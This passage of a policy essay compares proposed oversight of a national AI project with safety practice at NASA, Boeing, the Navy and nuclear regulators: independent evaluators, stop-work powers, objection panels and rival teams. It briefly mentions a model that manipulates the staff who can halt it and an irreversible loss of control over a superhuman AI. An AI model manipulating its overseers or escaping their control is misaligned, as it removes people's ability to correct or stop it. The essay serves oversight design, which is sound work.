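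The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would not work for the developer, but NASA's experience suggests that this advantage is not enough. Its inspectors at Kennedy Space Center were also government employees, yet their managers discouraged them from rejecting work, and many faults went unrecorded. Evaluators inside AI companies would need the authority to refuse a model and a duty to record what they found. Transformer reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin, so the evaluators might not start until a company that releases a model every three months had released six.

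Giving junior staff the power to stop work is a good idea with a mixed history. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to halt the line. In the AI project, a worker's request would go to one designated person, who would avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. NASA's managers also said any employee could halt an operation, but the Columbia investigators found otherwise. A project could check whether staff really had this power by tracking how often they used it and what happened to their careers afterwards.

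Someone could also use a pause to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would let anyone stop a run for up to an hour but require senior approval for a longer pause, which seems a reasonable compromise.

Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a reporting process from the US nuclear regulator, where a panel of three reviews a technical objection. Its members ideally come from outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can appeal. In the AI project, internal auditors could form the panel. But Boeing's delegated engineers also raised their doubts about MCAS inside the company, and those doubts never reached the FAA. A national project would therefore also need a route to someone outside it, such as a congressional committee with security clearance. A separate draft law, the Great American AI Act, would protect whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation, according to *Frequently Asked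 Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

The largest gap in the seven features is the lack of a rival team. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own group, which would encourage different ideas, but none of these groups would build a competing model. A government could keep two teams with separate training methods and have each try to break the other's model. Splitting the chips equally between them would halve the computing power available for the largest training run. But it would preserve a group of people with the skill to find a fault and no reason to hide it, which a merger usually eliminates.

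### The case against the comparison

The strongest objection to using the industrial record is that its successes depended on conditions AI lacks. Rocket teams became reliable by launching similar rockets many times, and submarine inspectors knew what force a hull had to withstand. Each new AI model can have abilities its developers did not predict, so the safety record of earlier models may be weak evidence that a new one is safe. If so, the industrial successes apply to AI less well than the failures do, because overconfidence and schedule pressure can occur with any technology.

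The older industries also learned from disasters. The Navy created SUBSAFE after losing Thresher, and the Air Force restored its checks after losing three Titans. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of an AI more powerful than people would be irreversible. If so, an organisation that became careful only after that catastrophe would be too late to recover from it.

Smaller incidents could provide the warning instead, as the Hugging Face break-in did for OpenAI. But NASA also had warnings, such as damaged O-rings and falling foam, and came to accept them. This lesson probably does apply to AI, because it concerns how people respond to trouble they have survived before.

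Safety culture may also matter less than how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic has said that developing safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is very easy, even a careless project might succeed, and if it is impossible, a careful one would fail unless it stopped. Culture would affect the engineering most if the difficulty lies somewhere in between.

Even in the impossible case, culture would affect whether a project recognised that it was in this position and stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses will probably be necessary, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them. The Air Force could make its rockets safer and still launch its satellites, but a national AI project might have to give up the goal the government created it for. The industrial record contains no example of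 a state-backed champion doing that willingly.
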